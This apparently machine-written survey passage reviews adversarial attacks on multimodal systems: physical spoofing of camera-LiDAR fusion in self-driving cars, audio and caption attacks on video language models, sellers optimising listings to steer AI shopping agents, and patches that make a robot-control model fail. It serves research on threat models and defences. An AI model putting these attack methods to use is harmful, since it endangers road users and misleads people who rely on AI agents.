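Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each give bad data in one frame out of a thousand. If the faults are independent, both sensors fail together in one frame out of a million. An attacker who can alter both will alter them in the same frame on purpose, so multiplying the two fault rates says nothing about the risk. What matters is whether anyone has the means and a motive to reach both sensors. (Even accidents aren't fully independent, since fog affects cameras and LiDARs alike.)

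The condition about coupling is also harder to meet than it sounds. Two sensors with separate wiring, mounts and software can still point at the same traffic cone, so an attacker who alters the cone may affect both streams.

### One object that acts on several sensors

*SoK* (2022), an older survey of spoofing attacks on robotic vehicles, points out that firing a laser, reshaping an object and placing an object can all produce the same false LiDAR points. Of these, reshaping an object also changes the camera image.

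Cao and colleagues built their attack, MSF-ADV, on this fact. They start with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone one metre high, and move points on its surface by up to 2 centimetres in each direction. At every step, they compute how the reshaped object would look to the camera and which points it would return to the LiDAR. They then use PGD to lower the confidence of both detectors. An attack counts as successful only if both detectors miss the object, because then no rule for merging their results can recover it.

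The attack was tested on camera and LiDAR models from two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware, by digitally inserting objects with optimised shapes into 100 KITTI scenes. Most tests put the object 7 metres ahead, roughly the braking distance at 40 kilometres an hour. Cones and benches escaped detection in every scene, and child-sized toy cars did so in 91 to 97% of scenes. Random dents of about the same size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so the attack's success depends on the optimisation rather than on denting alone. An object optimised for one pair of models also fooled other pairs about 75% of the time, which matters because the attack otherwise requires full knowledge of the models.

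The tests with real sensors are less complete:

- With a LiDAR on a full-sized car, which a person drove past a printed 75-centimetre cube, the detector found the cube in 1 of 108 frames. It found an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99. The team then lost access to the car and never tested a camera on it.
- On a miniature road, with a phone camera and a real LiDAR, both detectors missed a small printed cone at 18 of 20 positions. At least one detector found the ordinary cone at 19 of the 20. The positions corresponded to a distance of 3 to 3.5 metres at full scale, and the sensors did not move.
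- In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs at 30 kilometres an hour and stopped for the ordinary cone every time.

Cao and colleagues showed that one object can reach both sensors, but they did not run the whole attack on a real driverless car. The systems they tested merge the final decisions of separate detectors. They did not test models that learn how to fuse the data, which they left to later work.

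Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, attacked a model of that kind. They put a digital object on the roofs of cars in recorded scenes and optimised both its shape and its colours. A single object had to work on every car in a dataset. They counted an attack as successful if the car under the object disappeared or if the detector reported a car that wasn't there. The table gives success rates (%) on KITTI and on Xenith, a larger set of recordings from North American cities:

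| Detector | Object optimised against | KITTI | Xenith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and LiDAR | nothing (random shape and colours) | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Camera and LiDAR | the LiDAR branch | 10.1 | 15.3 |
| Camera and LiDAR | the camera branch | 28.4 | 49.6 |
| Camera and LiDAR | both branches | 34.7 | 49.8 |
| LiDAR only | the LiDAR detector | 33.2 | 32.6 |

Adding a camera protected the detector well against an object designed to fool the LiDAR, but it also gave the attacker an easier target. On Xenith, attacks optimised against both branches of the fused detector succeed more often than attacks on the LiDAR-only detector.

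Some of the false cars appeared far behind the real one. The model attaches image features to laser points, and two things next to each other in an image can be 50 metres apart on the road. Features from the roof object therefore ended up on distant points, an error that can't occur in a detector with no camera.

Adversarial training combined with a noise-reducing step in the camera branch cut the attack's success rate on Xenith from 49.8% to 10.8%, with little loss of clean performance. This defense was much better at recovering hidden cars than at removing false ones. Tu and colleagues never built the object, so their figures don't include the effects of printing, weather or real sunlight.

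Patches can also work against pairs of visible-light and thermal cameras. Colour doesn't show in a thermal picture, but a patch of heat-insulating material has the same outline in both pictures, so an attacker can optimise the outline. Research on physical attacks on thermal data is active, and a survey by Li and colleagues lists a 2026 attack on object detectors tested on LLVIP and FLIR, two collections that contain thermal pictures.

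An attacker in the physical world can also reach radar. In their survey, Khan and colleagues describe a study by Zhu and colleagues in which objects interfered with camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time and got past checks that rely on redundancy. The study used reflective materials such as metal foil to disturb radar, together with patches for the camera. The attacker had full knowledge of the models. The survey does not include success rates.

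### Why one object's perturbations are coupled

An attacker with a printed object reaches every sensor that detects it, which looks like an all-source adversary. But this attacker can't choose the change in each stream freely. Let θ describe the object's shape and colours, and θ₀ those of an ordinary object. The model receives

altered image = C(θ)

altered point cloud = L(θ)

subject to ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ ε

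where C and L are the picture and the point cloud that the sensors record with the object in the scene. There is only one budget, and it limits the object. Once the attacker has chosen θ, both streams follow from it.

This restriction can protect a model. Suppose an attacker can push part of a cone's surface in or out by s centimetres, with s between −2 and 2. The camera detector finds the cone if 1 − s is above zero, and the LiDAR detector finds it if 1 + s is above zero. An attacker who could edit the two streams separately could give the camera detector an image of a cone with s = 2 and the LiDAR detector the points from a cone with s = −2, and both would miss it. A real cone can't have both shapes, so at least one detector finds it whatever value of s the attacker prints.

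If the LiDAR detector also depended on 1 − s, a cone with s = 2 would fool both detectors, and the coupling would not hinder the attacker. MSF-ADV's results suggest that the systems Cao and colleagues attacked are closer to this second case. An attacker who can adjust thousands of points on a shape probably has enough freedom to fool both detectors at once.

An object's colour affects the camera but hardly affects the LiDAR, so an attacker can use it to change one stream largely without changing the other. The object that Tu and colleagues optimised has 162 corner points, whose 486 coordinates affect both streams, and 24,000 colour values that the attacker can use against the camera alone. This may partly explain why the camera branch was so much easier to attack. Cao and colleagues left the colours unchanged because strange colours would make a traffic cone conspicuous.

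Coupling also means that a test aimed at one sensor may not be a single-source test. When Tu and colleagues aimed their object at the camera branch, they ignored the LiDAR branch in the optimisation, but the object still appeared in the LiDAR data. The first four rows of the table therefore all involve changes to both streams. They show which branch is worth optimising against, but provide little evidence about an attacker who can reach only one sensor. On KITTI, a random object succeeds 7.6% of the time, and optimising against the LiDAR branch raised that by only 2.5 points.

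The usual budgets don't describe this attacker well. An all-source test covers a printed object only if its budgets allow every change the object could make to each stream. A new cone in the road replaces whole patches of the picture, changing many pixels by far more than 8/255. A model could pass an all-source test at that budget and still miss the cone. Budgets large enough to allow the cone would also allow many pairs of pictures and point clouds that no object can produce, and most models would fail the test. It makes more sense to limit the object's size, shape and position and compute both streams from it, as Cao and Tu and their colleagues did.

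The same object also has to work from one frame to the next as the car approaches. Cao and colleagues found that a cone optimised for a single position worked about 80% of the time at other distances between 5 and 35 metres. Optimising it over many positions raised the success rate to over 95%. A digital attacker could avoid this problem by computing a new perturbation for every frame.

### When one sensor is enough

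In many detectors, a clean sensor can't correct for one that is under attack. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, attacked six models that fuse camera and LiDAR data by changing only the camera images. They chose the camera because a printed patch is cheaper than the laser diodes or industrial 3D printer that a LiDAR attack may need.

Their method first searches for the parts of the picture where a change does most harm. In four of the models, these were the objects themselves. In the other two, both versions of BEVFusion, the whole scene was sensitive, including the empty road. Each type calls for a different attack:

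- A patch on the target object lowered the detection score for that object from 0.728 to 0.156, averaged over the six models. Other objects were hardly affected.
- A patch on the road lowered the two BEVFusion models' mAP from 0.824 to 0.353 and from 0.886 to 0.553. It made almost no difference to the other four. Cheng and colleagues designed this patch for a car that is standing still, for example at a junction.

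The same kind of object patch lowered a camera-only model's score by 90%, compared with 69 to 89% for the fused models. The clean LiDAR data helped only a little. Whether a lower score means a missed object depends on the score at which the car starts to react.

For their physical test, Cheng and colleagues photographed pedestrians and a printed patch on a closed road, using a camera on a tripod rather than a car. They then replaced the front camera view in 30 recorded frames with these photographs. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. They kept the LiDAR data from the original recording, so they assumed that the patch leaves the point cloud unchanged. That is reasonable for a flat sheet, although ink can affect how strongly a surface reflects laser light.

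Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, had found something similar in AVOD, the detector whose LiDAR stream was more vulnerable in Wang and colleagues' 2020 study. Small changes to the camera pixels made AVOD miss 94.17% of vehicles. A single patch used on all vehicles hid 64.03% of them, while patches of random noise hid none. All these attacks were digital, without a printed patch or a moving car.

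An image optimised against AVOD did a great deal of harm, which is surprising because the model relies mainly on its LiDAR. When Park and colleagues paired the image from one scene with the point cloud from another, the model still placed its boxes according to the LiDAR data in 91% of cases, so an ordinary image from the wrong scene did little harm. A sensor that has little influence on ordinary inputs can therefore still be enough for an attacker.

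### Attacks on the LiDAR itself

To add a false point to a LiDAR scan, an attacker detects the sensor's pulse with a photodiode, waits, and fires a pulse back. A longer wait makes the point appear farther away. Early equipment could control few points per frame. The 2019 attack *Adv-LiDAR* placed about 60, and *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) raised this to 200 on a Velodyne VLP-16, a common older sensor.

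Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether a camera protects against false LiDAR points. At first, when they placed up to 200 points in the shape of a car on an empty stretch of road, most of the fused detectors reported the false car less than 5% of the time, because the camera image contained no car there. The exception, EPNet, reports so many false cars even without an attack that its failure isn't very informative.

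Hallyburton and colleagues then placed the false points directly in front of or behind a real car, as seen from the victim. They call this the frustum attack, after the pyramid-shaped region that projects to the car's outline in the picture. A single camera can measure a car's direction but can't reliably measure its distance. The picture therefore shows a car in the same direction as the false points, and the two sensors' readings are consistent.

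The simulations covered over 75 million such attacks on KITTI, against three LiDAR-only detectors and four fused ones. Nearly every real car 15 to 40 metres away could be used to create a false car in every detector. In most cases, fewer than 20 points were enough on average. In one example, 20 false points 7 metres behind a car outweighed the car's 238 genuine points, and the detector placed the car at the false position.

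"Could be used" means that at least one of the many combinations of distance and number of points worked. An attacker on the road can't try them all on the same frame, so a single attempt would succeed less often. But the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the detector, only the rough position of a real car.

The physical test used a VLP-16 LiDAR, a photodiode, a laser and a lens. The team placed the laser behind the target car, just high enough to reach the LiDAR over the car's roof, and could move the false points steadily nearer or further away. They repeated this with the target car moving while the laser and the LiDAR stood still. They had not fully demonstrated it with the laser also moving, as an attack from another vehicle in traffic would require.

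This single-source attack gets past a comparison between sensors because the clean camera provides no reliable information about the one thing the attacker changes. A radar or a stereo camera measures distance independently and might expose the false car. The premise about clean sensors therefore holds only if a second sensor is clean and measures the quantity under attack.

In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used laser pulses to corrupt the position estimate of a system that locates itself by matching successive LiDAR scans. The attack worked in real urban and indoor settings where older attacks often fail. Their defence compares the position estimate with readings from inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's own movement and which the laser doesn't affect. It detected the attack accurately and reduced the error in position.

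Some newer LiDARs fire their pulses at irregular times, so an attacker can't predict when to reply, and some give each pulse a recognisable pattern. Both features make it difficult to inject a chosen pattern of points, according to *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey that summarises Sato and colleagues' tests of newer sensors. But in the same tests, they found a way to remove objects without synchronising with the LiDAR.

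Removal attacks of this kind send pulses much more often than the LiDAR does, so almost every measurement picks up a false return. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes the resulting point cloud as close to random noise, and reports that earlier countermeasures did not reliably stop detectors from missing pedestrians. A vehicle that detects the noise can fall back on its camera or pull over. It has no such warning when an attacker injects a false car in a plausible place, so protection against precise injection is still worth having.

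Attackers have become more capable against older sensors. *Navigating Threats* describes PLA-LiDAR, an attack that synchronises its laser with the sensor's scanning and can inject thousands of points. The survey also describes a test in which the attacker's vehicle and the victim's drove at similar speeds. This makes aiming easier because the target hardly moves relative to the laser, so the test doesn't show that someone at the roadside could hit a car passing at 50 kilometres an hour.

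### Which adversary fits which attacker

The premises about physics, equipment and timing hold for someone who combines a sticker with a laser, but not for someone who leaves a misshapen cone in the road, because one object reaches both sensors without any need to synchronise separate attacks. Single-source tests are therefore not sufficient for a car that may encounter such objects. They are still needed, since a printed patch is the cheapest attack here and worked on all six models that Cheng and colleagues tried.

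A budget-split adversary matches none of these attackers, because once two devices are in place, turning one up doesn't turn the other down.

The table matches each attacker to an adversary, counting streams rather than sensors.

| Attacker | Access needed | Streams reached | Matching adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts a printed patch on a car, a person or the road | A surface in the camera's view | Camera image and anything computed from it | Single-source if the camera feeds only one stream, with a limit on the patch's area |
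| Adds false points to an older LiDAR | Line of sight and a synchronised laser | LiDAR point cloud | Single-source, including attacks that agree with the clean camera |
| Floods a LiDAR with rapid pulses | Line of sight, no synchronisation | LiDAR point cloud | Single-source, with no small budget |
| Leaves a reshaped object in the road | A short time on the road | Camera and LiDAR, perhaps radar | All-source, with coupled perturbations |
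| Carries an object on a car's roof | A vehicle near the victim | Camera and LiDAR | All-source, with coupled shapes but free colours |
| Wears a patch with an optimised outline | Being in view | Visible-light and thermal cameras | All-source, with coupled perturbations |
| Combines an infrared projector with a LiDAR laser | Line of sight to both sensors, timing within 10 to 50 milliseconds | Camera and LiDAR | All-source, with a coordinated attack |

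## Which streams an attacker with digital access can reach

Someone who attacks through files or data connections can usually set each pixel, sound sample or word exactly, without needing a printer or laser. Whether a single-source, budget-split or all-source adversary matches this attacker depends on which of the model's inputs they supply.

| Attacker | Streams they control | What stays clean | Matching adversary |
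|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads a video, or an image with a caption | Picture, sound and text | The platform's own instructions to the model | All-source |
| Publishes a picture, recording or document that someone else's assistant later reads | Usually one | The user's question and other material | Single-source |
| Sells goods on a platform | Picture and text of their own listing | Customer ratings and other listings | All-source, for one item |
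| Breaks into a vehicle's network | Every feed that passes through the part they control | Feeds on other connections | Single-source or all-source, with no small budget |

These rows have exceptions. An assistant may take both text and pictures from a web page, so the page's publisher can control two streams. In a vehicle, an intruder with access to one camera's cable controls that camera's feed, while one with access to the computer that combines the feeds controls them all and can replace or delay whole frames.

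An attack can also target several kinds of data while altering only one. *Watch, Listen, Understand, Mislead* (Mustakim, Islam and colleagues, 2025) presents a "tri-modal" attack on models that judge whether short videos are appropriate. The researchers wrote misleading descriptions of the picture, sound and overall meaning of each of 1,009 videos. They left the videos unaltered, so the whole attack reached the model as text. It succeeded over 90% of the time on most models.

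Descriptions that flatly contradicted the video often failed because the models detected the mismatch. Descriptions that kept the facts but changed their meaning, for example by presenting laughter as mockery, worked better. The clean streams therefore gave some protection against false facts but little against false interpretations. An uploader could try this only if the platform passed long captions to its model, since the three descriptions together average almost 2,000 characters.

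### Sellers and their own listings

Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, study a seller who wants AI shopping agents to pick their product. The seller can edit only their own picture and text, and sees only the agent's final choice. A language model rewrites the description and chooses which idea the altered picture should convey, so that the two support each other. The attack is therefore a coordinated all-source attack on one item among several. Jiang and colleagues report that it steered agents' choices much more effectively than earlier methods. Xian and colleagues assume a similar seller but perturb features that no seller can edit directly.

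A seller may need to alter only one of its two streams to change an agent's choices. In a small test in *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), adding false promotional cues to the picture of one pack of Diet Pepsi raised its share of an agent's choices from 10% to 76.67%. When a low customer rating was also shown, its share was only 23.33%. The rating is a clean input that the seller can't edit, and it removed much of the effect but not all of it.

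### Attacks through sound alone

*SoundBreak* tests an attacker who controls only a video's soundtrack. The model also receives the frames and a typed question, both unaltered. The attacker has full knowledge of the model and uses it to compute one ten-second perturbation. The same perturbation is added, on repeat, to every soundtrack, so the attacker doesn't need to know the video or the question in advance.

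The study tested six aims for the perturbation, separately and together. The table gives success rates (%) for four versions of the perturbation, all trained on AVQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday scenes. Music-AVQA has questions about musical performances, and AVSD asks for descriptions of home videos. The rates cover only answers that were right before the attack.

| Aim of the perturbation | AVQA | Music-AVQA | AVSD |
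|---|---|---|---|
| Make the correct answer less likely | 10.3 | 10.7 | 50.4 |
| Make the model give more weight to the sound | 56.2 | 9.8 | 43.9 |
| Move the sound's features away from the clean ones | 89.1 | 12.9 | 57.0 |
| All six aims together | 96.0 | 13.8 | 59.5 |

With all six aims combined, the attack lowered VideoLLaMA2's accuracy on AVQA from 95.6% to 3.9%. That is worse than guessing, so the altered sound did more than remove useful information. The model's average attention score for the sound, which reflects how much weight it gives that input, rose from 9.0 to 29.2, while its score for the video fell only from 15.5 to 13.3.

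*SoundBreak* argues that an attack on one stream is the realistic threat, because coordinating changes to several streams is difficult and easy to detect, and because an attacker can reach the sound through a compromised microphone, a loudspeaker or a transmission channel. The first reason is convincing for a third party but not for an uploader, whose picture and sound are in the same file. The second describes conditions the study did not test, since it added every perturbation digitally and left room echo and lossy compression to later work.

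A person listening to the attacked audio would also notice the perturbation, although many automated systems have no human listener. The attack's budgets ranged from 0.3 to 1.0, where 1.0 is the largest value a recording can hold. By the study's signal-to-noise measure, the combined perturbation had about four times the power of the original sound, and the version that targets only the sound's features had about one and a half times the power.

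Perturbations made on one model succeeded less than 5% of the time on another. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the test used the aim in the table's first row, which succeeded only 10.3% of the time on VideoLLaMA2 itself. More training clips and optimisation steps raised this to 93.2%, but the transfer test did not use the stronger version. The perturbation did transfer to Whisper, a speech recogniser, where it succeeded 98.2% of the time, probably because it drowned out the speech.

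### One input and two inputs on a robot

*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on OpenVLA, a model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The tests used a simulated robot on tasks such as putting a carton of orange juice into a basket. The table gives the share of task attempts that failed, averaged over the task groups in each test.

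| Input altered | Attack | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Misleading text before the instruction | 40.5 |
| Instruction | Word changes chosen with the model's gradients | 79.2 |
| Instruction | Meaningless code after the instruction | 82.3 |
| Image | Random Gaussian noise | 48.5 |
| Image | Optimised patch that imitates an object in the scene | 75.4 |
| Image | Optimised patch on the robot's arm | 100 |
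| Both | Four versions of a combined attack | 95.6 to 100 |

The combined attack did more damage than every single-input attack except the patch on the arm. That patch alone made every attempt fail, so an attacker who can place it gains nothing from also having access to the instruction.

Yan and colleagues give no failure rates for clean inputs, so it is hard to tell how many of the failures the attacks caused. Assuming that altered inputs don't help the robot, the failure rate under the weakest attack in each group is a rough upper limit on the clean rate. These rates were 14.3% for tasks about position, 43.3% for tasks about identifying objects, 19.0% for tasks with varied goals and 33.3% for tasks with many steps. On the object tasks, the robot may have failed quite often without any attack.

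The combined test may also be unfair to the robot. Each of its four versions belongs to one task group, and the published results for that version cover only the other three. This suggests the test paired instructions and scenes from different groups. If so, the robot sometimes received an instruction that didn't fit the scene, and failing the original task might have been reasonable.

*SoundBreak* and the robot study both show that altering a single stream can break a model. Neither measures how often real attackers control one stream or several. A robot normally gets its instructions from its user and its images from its own camera. A stranger who leaves an object in view therefore reaches only the images, while an intruder in the robot's software could reach both.

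### Several inputs computed from one record

Some models receive two inputs that software computes from the same data. Ma (2026), in *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, turned 15-day stretches of Chinese gold prices into two images. One charts prices and trading volume, and the other shows 15 technical indicators, which are statistics that traders calculate from such data. The models predicted whether the price would rise or fall the next day, counting only moves of at least 0.6%.

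Ma attacked each image separately and then both together, changing each pixel by up to 1/255. The scores below are correlations between predicted and actual movements. A score of 1 means every prediction is right, 0 is no better than guessing, and −1 means every prediction is wrong.

| Model | Clean | Chart attacked | Indicators attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, early fusion | 0.089 | −0.104 | −0.094 | −0.317 |
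| Small network, late fusion | 0.121 | −0.029 | 0.084 | −0.072 |
| ResNet-18, late fusion | 0.095 | −0.774 | −1.000 | −1.000 |

Late fusion helped the small network when only one image changed, especially when that image showed the indicators. With ResNet-18, a larger network, it helped a little against the chart attack, where the score was −0.774, compared with −0.952 for a version that received only the chart. But an attack on the indicators alone still made every prediction wrong. Before any attack, all three models predicted only slightly better than chance.

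An attacker who can alter the price record would instead face a single limit on changes to that record, as with the reshaped cone. Both images are derived from the record. For example, if one indicator is the five-day average closing price, raising one day's closing price by 1% moves one bar in the chart and raises up to five values of the indicator by about 0.2% each.

Separate pixel budgets are too generous to this attacker because they allow the chart to suggest a rise while the indicators suggest a fall, a combination that may not correspond to any price record. They are also too strict, because they exclude ordinary changes to a price. Moving a line in the chart by one pixel switches some pixels between black and white, a change of 255 levels against a budget of 1. The result of the pixel test therefore doesn't show whether a model can withstand a false price. Ma similarly describes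 the attack as a stress test of the images, not a realistic financial attack.

A defence that recomputes the indicators from the prices would expose an attacker who edited one image, but not one who edited the record, because the two images would still match. Similarly, if a video model receives both a soundtrack and an automatic transcript of it, altering the soundtrack can change both inputs.

### Letting the user choose the inputs

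A login system may accept a face, an iris or a hand, so that someone with an injured hand can still get in. An attacker can then also choose what to present. In *Flexibility Has a Price*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the risk for a system that accepts any of the seven combinations of these three modalities. Each combination had its own threshold, set to accept about 1% of impostors. The impostors in the test presented another person's genuine face, iris and hand images.

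The weakest combination accepted 1.21% of impostor trials, but 4.42% got past at least one of the seven. The choice therefore gives an attacker more than the weakest entry, because different impostors get past different combinations. If p_S is the share that combination S accepts and U is the share that at least one combination accepts, then

largest p_S ≤ U ≤ sum of all p_S

Here the three values are 1.21%, 4.42% and 7.45%. The exact risk depends on how much the successes overlap, as it does for an attacker who picks the most damaging stream for each input. Most of the risk comes from the single modalities. Accepting only a face, an iris or a hand on its own already gives 3.31%, because almost no impostor got past two of them.

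The advantage of switching combinations grows with the number of attempts. An impostor who always presented the face got in 1.03% of the time, no matter how often they resubmitted the same image. One who switched combinations after each rejection got in about 2.1% of the time within two attempts, 3.3% within three and 4.4% within seven.

The evidence for a large effect comes from one dataset, in which the faces come from different people than the irises and hands do. In a second dataset, with 43 people's faces and voices, the risk rose only from 1.68% to 2.52%. That difference came from eleven trials and could be due to chance.

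Wang and colleagues propose setting the permitted combinations, thresholds and number of attempts together, so that total risk stays below a target. Stricter thresholds reject more genuine users, so their method checks that people who can present only some modalities still get in often enough.

They leave out forged faces and other spoofing, which could matter far more. With flexible login, someone with a convincing forgery of one person's face needs only one entry that accepts a face alone. If the system always required all three modalities, the attacker would also have to forge the iris and the hand.

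### What limits a digital attacker

A small norm budget is meant to keep people from noticing a difference from the original. When the attacker made the video, nobody else has seen the original, so the attacker can openly add a voice or printed words, as in Chen and Ghadiyaram's tests. *Visual Persuasion* (2026), a study of how product photographs influence vision-language models, allows any change to the background, props or people as long as the product stays exactly the same. The edited photograph can differ greatly from the original in most of its pixels and still look like an ordinary advertisement.

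Content filters are often the more important limit. *GEO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attempts to manipulate AI rankings, lets one of its attackers add at most 60 words to a product description, which must read as natural sales copy and may not address the AI. A language model also checks descriptions for text written to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. *SCI-Defense* (2026) uses a language model to score how manipulative a description is. The score is meant to be low for one plainly stated safety certificate and high for a pile of endorsements. Both checks cover only text, so a seller might get round them by putting the same claims in the picture. A test of sellers should therefore filter images as well as text.

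Sellers are also limited by honesty rules, which no distance can measure because an honest rewrite can change every word of a description, while a lie may change only one number. The seller that Jiang and colleagues study is not allowed to give false information. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) similarly tells a language model not to invent features when it rewrites a listing to appeal to AI buyers.

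A person reviewing a shop's listings can compare a suspect picture with those of other products, even without the original. Jiang and colleagues measure detection this way, by having a detector pick the most suspicious item on the page. With eight films on a page, random guessing would find the altered one 12.5% of the time.

Platforms often resize pictures and compress sound, which can destroy a perturbation before it reaches the model. To guard against this, Jiang and colleagues optimise the picture over many random crops so that it still works at different sizes. A test should therefore send each altered file through the same upload process as an ordinary one.

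Limits on queries restrict an attacker who learns by trial and error. The shopping attack needs a query to test each new wording. In the login system that Wang and colleagues designed, every attempt counts towards the limit, including those that fail or that the system aborts. An attacker with few attempts has to divide them, for example between new pictures and new wordings, or between a face and a hand. This is the closest digital equivalent of a budget-split adversary, though the attacker divides attempts, not perturbation size. Preparing the attack on public models can make such a limit less effective. Jiang and colleagues built their altered pictures on 19 public versions of CLIP, and in a separate test of the method, the pictures changed GPT-4o's descriptions 65.8% of the time.
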